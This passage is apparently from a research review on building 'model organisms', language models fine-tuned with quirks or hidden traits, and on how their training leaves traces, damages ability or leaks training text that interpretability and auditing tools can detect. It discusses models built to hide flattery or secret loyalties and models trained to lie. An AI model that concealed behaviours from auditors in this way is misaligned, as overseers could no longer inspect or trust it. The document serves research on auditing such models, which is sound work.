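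τ²/M + σ²/(M · k)

Suppose τ is 20 points, σ is 3 points and an experimenter has ten training runs. Ten seeds of one method leave a standard deviation of 20 points, while two seeds of each of five methods leave 9. Even 9 is optimistic, because the formula is only right if the methods are random draws from the ways a trait could arise. Six of the seven methods here add the quirk to a finished model, so their results could all be wrong in the same direction.

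The experiment covers only harmless quirks in models with about a billion parameters. Szablewski and colleagues say the next step is to test larger models and safety-relevant quirks. They also expect quirks to be harder to detect when a model acquires them earlier in training.

### The dispute over degraded models

Arcadia Alignment asked whether model organisms still behave normally apart from their trained-in trait. The team tested the personas that Maiya and colleagues had trained into small chat models, several models with emergent misalignment, and AuditBench, a set of models that hide behaviours such as flattery or secret loyalties. Most did well on MMLU, but they were worse than the original models at following instructions and predicting web text, and almost all had less coherent preferences.

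Reading the outputs revealed two stranger faults in an AuditBench model trained to defer to users. The model was built from Qwen3-14B, which reasons in a marked block before it answers. Qwen3-14B used the block correctly every time, but the trained version did so only 56% of the time. Otherwise, it filled the block with junk tokens or left out the markers.

The second fault was that training text leaked into the models' responses. AuditBench's synthetic documents describe a fictional AI system called PRISM-4. The team collected 18,584 completions from Qwen models trained on such documents, and 15.2% of them mentioned PRISM-4 or its fictional maker. In a sample of 300 such completions, 41% of the mentions were unrelated to the prompt, which implies that about 6% of all completions contained an irrelevant mention. For example, one prompt asked what had inspired the author of a book, and the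 flattery model's response credited PRISM-4's "unique communication patterns".

Several readers thought the title claimed too much. One of AuditBench's developers said they had trained the Qwen models without reasoning, in a new chat format that lacked the markers, and that this probably caused the broken blocks. Their main results came from Llama models. Another reader had seen similar training badly damage Qwen3-32B's reasoning. The fault may therefore be common, but it comes from a particular choice of training format.

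A third reader considered most of the other evidence weak or expected. Poor prediction of web text may not matter in a chat model. The drops on MMLU were small, and the larger ones came from models trained to be poetic, flattering or funny, which the reader would not expect to do well on multiple-choice questions. Such models should also be worse at following precise instructions. The reader was surprised only that a Llama model trained for "goodness" had also got worse at this, and accepted that the models might really have lost coherent preferences. The reader thought the problems matter for tests of auditing tools but not for work on strong character training or emergent misalignment.

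Nobody gave a reason to dismiss the leaks, and another group of researchers reported in the comments finding similar ones in many public organisms outside AuditBench. Their method has an organism complete many openings, then ranks the completions by how much less likely they are under a trusted model than under the organism. Completions that revealed the trained behaviour often appeared among the top ten or hundred, and some repeated training examples word for word.

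An arbitrary quirk could help settle the rest of the dispute. If a poetic model ignores an instruction to answer in one word, this may be part of its character, but a fondness for submarines gives a model no reason to follow instructions badly, so any decline has to come from the training. In *How to Train Your Model Organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026), two OLMo models expressed the cake quirk equally often, at about 71% on the paper's test, but one repeated itself in ordinary conversation while the other answered normally. Training can therefore cause this kind of damage, and matching models on how often they express a quirk does not detect it.

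They then tested 19 of the Lottery models for general ability. Quirks were more legible to the logit lens in models that had preserved more of their original's knowledge (rank correlation 0.76) and conversational ability (0.61). Fine-tuning can thus distort readability in both directions, since an overlearned concept makes a quirk too easy to find and general damage may make it harder to find. The correlations do not establish that damage was the cause, and the 19 models are not independent cases because they share only three quirks.

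### Which problems are specific to arbitrary traits?

Most of these problems affect any implanted trait. The model organisms with readable traces included six trained on harmful advice. For three of them, the agent could tell from the activation results, without prompting the model, that the training data was misaligned or the model's behaviour was abnormal. AuditBench's leaks came from models with loaded traits such as flattery. An experimenter who implants a loaded trait such as evil, instead of an arbitrary quirk about bees, therefore still has to check for traces, leaks or damage.

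Wang, Bau and Wallace also built organisms with three loaded traits, all biases in medical reasoning, such as recommending lower doses for Asian patients. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on multiple-choice questions with biased answers, along with similar questions that lacked the triggering detail and kept their original answers. These models showed almost no readable traces on unrelated text, even when the researchers mixed in no other data. So narrow training does not always leave readable traces. The contrasting examples may have helped prevent them, and so may the short answers, which gave the model little text to overfit to.

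Whether more capable models had more readable biases depended on the bias. The Jacobian lens revealed more about racial bias in models with better medical accuracy (a correlation of 0.49), but less about gender bias in models with better conversational ability (−0.40). The positive correlations for the cake, food and submarine quirks would have been poor predictors of the gender result.

Arbitrary traits are more likely than ordinary ones to be strange, which can make them harder to implant robustly. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, used synthetic documents to implant 24 false facts in Llama 3.3 70B, one at a time. Plausible facts, such as the golfer Dustin Johnson rejecting a move to the LIV tour in 2022, usually survived challenges, and the model represented them much as it represents true statements. Facts that contradict basic knowledge were brittle, and the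 model represented them differently from true statements. One version of the model used an inverse cube law of gravity to solve physics problems, but called the law false when asked to criticise a text that stated it.

The habit of answering a prohibition with facts about bees contradicts nothing, because a habit is not a factual claim, but it is very unlike the assistant's normal behavior. If bizarre habits behave like implausible facts, a model may keep them separate from its other dispositions. Experiments on the bee habit would then underestimate how well a more ordinary trait integrates with them. The liking for spreadsheets in *Story Imprinting* is arbitrary but not bizarre, so comparing its internal representation with that of the bee habit would be a good test. This problem is not confined to silly traits, since malice is also very unlike the assistant.

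Unlike arbitrary traits, other implanted traits such as dishonesty have natural counterparts. Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) argue in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* that models trained to lie may be poor proxies for naturally occurring dishonesty. They instead study Chinese models whose developers trained them to censor topics such as the Tiananmen Square protests. These models occasionally answer correctly, so they evidently know the facts. Researchers can check findings about implanted dishonesty against them. They can't do the same for a quirk like answering prohibitions with bees, because no company has released a model that does this. The closest natural case is the goblin metaphors in OpenAI's models, but outsiders cannot inspect those models' activations.

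Some conclusions need such a check more than others. Because the design was counterbalanced, a side effect of fine-tuning that favours neither animal cannot explain why the assistant prefers the friendly helper's animal. The size of that preference is less certain, because it shrank when the researchers mixed in text resembling pretraining data, as one would expect if narrow training had exaggerated it.

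### Remedies and what they cost

Mixing in unrelated data is the simplest remedy. Minder, Dumas and colleagues kept 40,000 documents about a false fact and added increasing amounts of pretraining text. Adding one document for every ten reduced the traces substantially, and with equal amounts the agent could no longer reliably identify even the subject. But the models also learned the false fact less well, especially a Llama model with a billion parameters, where the traces had faded fastest. Training on fewer documents had similar effects on both the traces and the learning of the false fact.

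When Szablewski and colleagues held expression rates equal, mixing looked less useful. In eight comparisons using activation oracles on OLMo models, mixing made the quirk clearly harder to read in two, clearly easier in two, and changed little in four. So some of the earlier benefit may have come from models learning the fact less well. The two studies also differ in their data and measures, and about 36% of the conversational dataset that Szablewski and colleagues used for mixing were duplicates.

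The kind of added data matters too. When Wang, Bau and Wallace mixed general chat data into the training of their medical models, the models' written reasoning became less like the original model's in all six comparisons. With one chat dataset, 11.1% of the reasoning took the form of bullet lists, compared with 1.5% in the original model. They advise against adding chat data unless there is another reason for it. In an experiment that counts a feature of style, a researcher could mistake this side effect for the result.

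They recommend preference training instead of supervised fine-tuning. On all three medical biases, it preserved more of the original model, especially its medical accuracy. Preference training requires a rejected answer for every preferred one. The rejected answer is easy to write for a quirk like submarines, because the two answers only need to differ in the quirk.

Their other remedy is to average the two models' weights, with a weight of q on the organism and 1 − q on the original. With a LoRA adapter, this means multiplying the adapter by q. In one model with an age bias, lowering q from 1 to 0.8 did not reduce the expression rate, but at 0.6 or below the bias became too weak for their purposes. As q fell, medical accuracy rose from 82% towards 97% of the original model's. Merging is very easy to try, but experimenters have to measure the expression rate again at each setting, and a quirk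 that starts out weak leaves little room to lower q.

Integrated training most closely resembles how a trait might arise in practice, but it requires the most training examples of these methods. For the cake quirk, OLMo trained on about 378,000 examples, roughly 9,000 of which contained a false fact. Preference training on the finished model produced the quirk at a similar rate with 2,688 examples, and training on synthetic documents came fairly close with 960. Integrated training also requires the developer's original post-training data, which few companies publish.

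Distillation from a teacher that learned its quirk through preference training is much cheaper and produces models that are at least as hard to interpret. Szablewski and colleagues recommend including such students in tests of interpretability tools. But this difficulty doesn't make the students realistic, because no company gives its model a trait by copying it from a quirky model of another family. A persona researcher who uses only distilled models therefore replaces one unusual training history with another. Distilled models are most useful alongside models trained in other ways, to check whether a finding depends on the training method.
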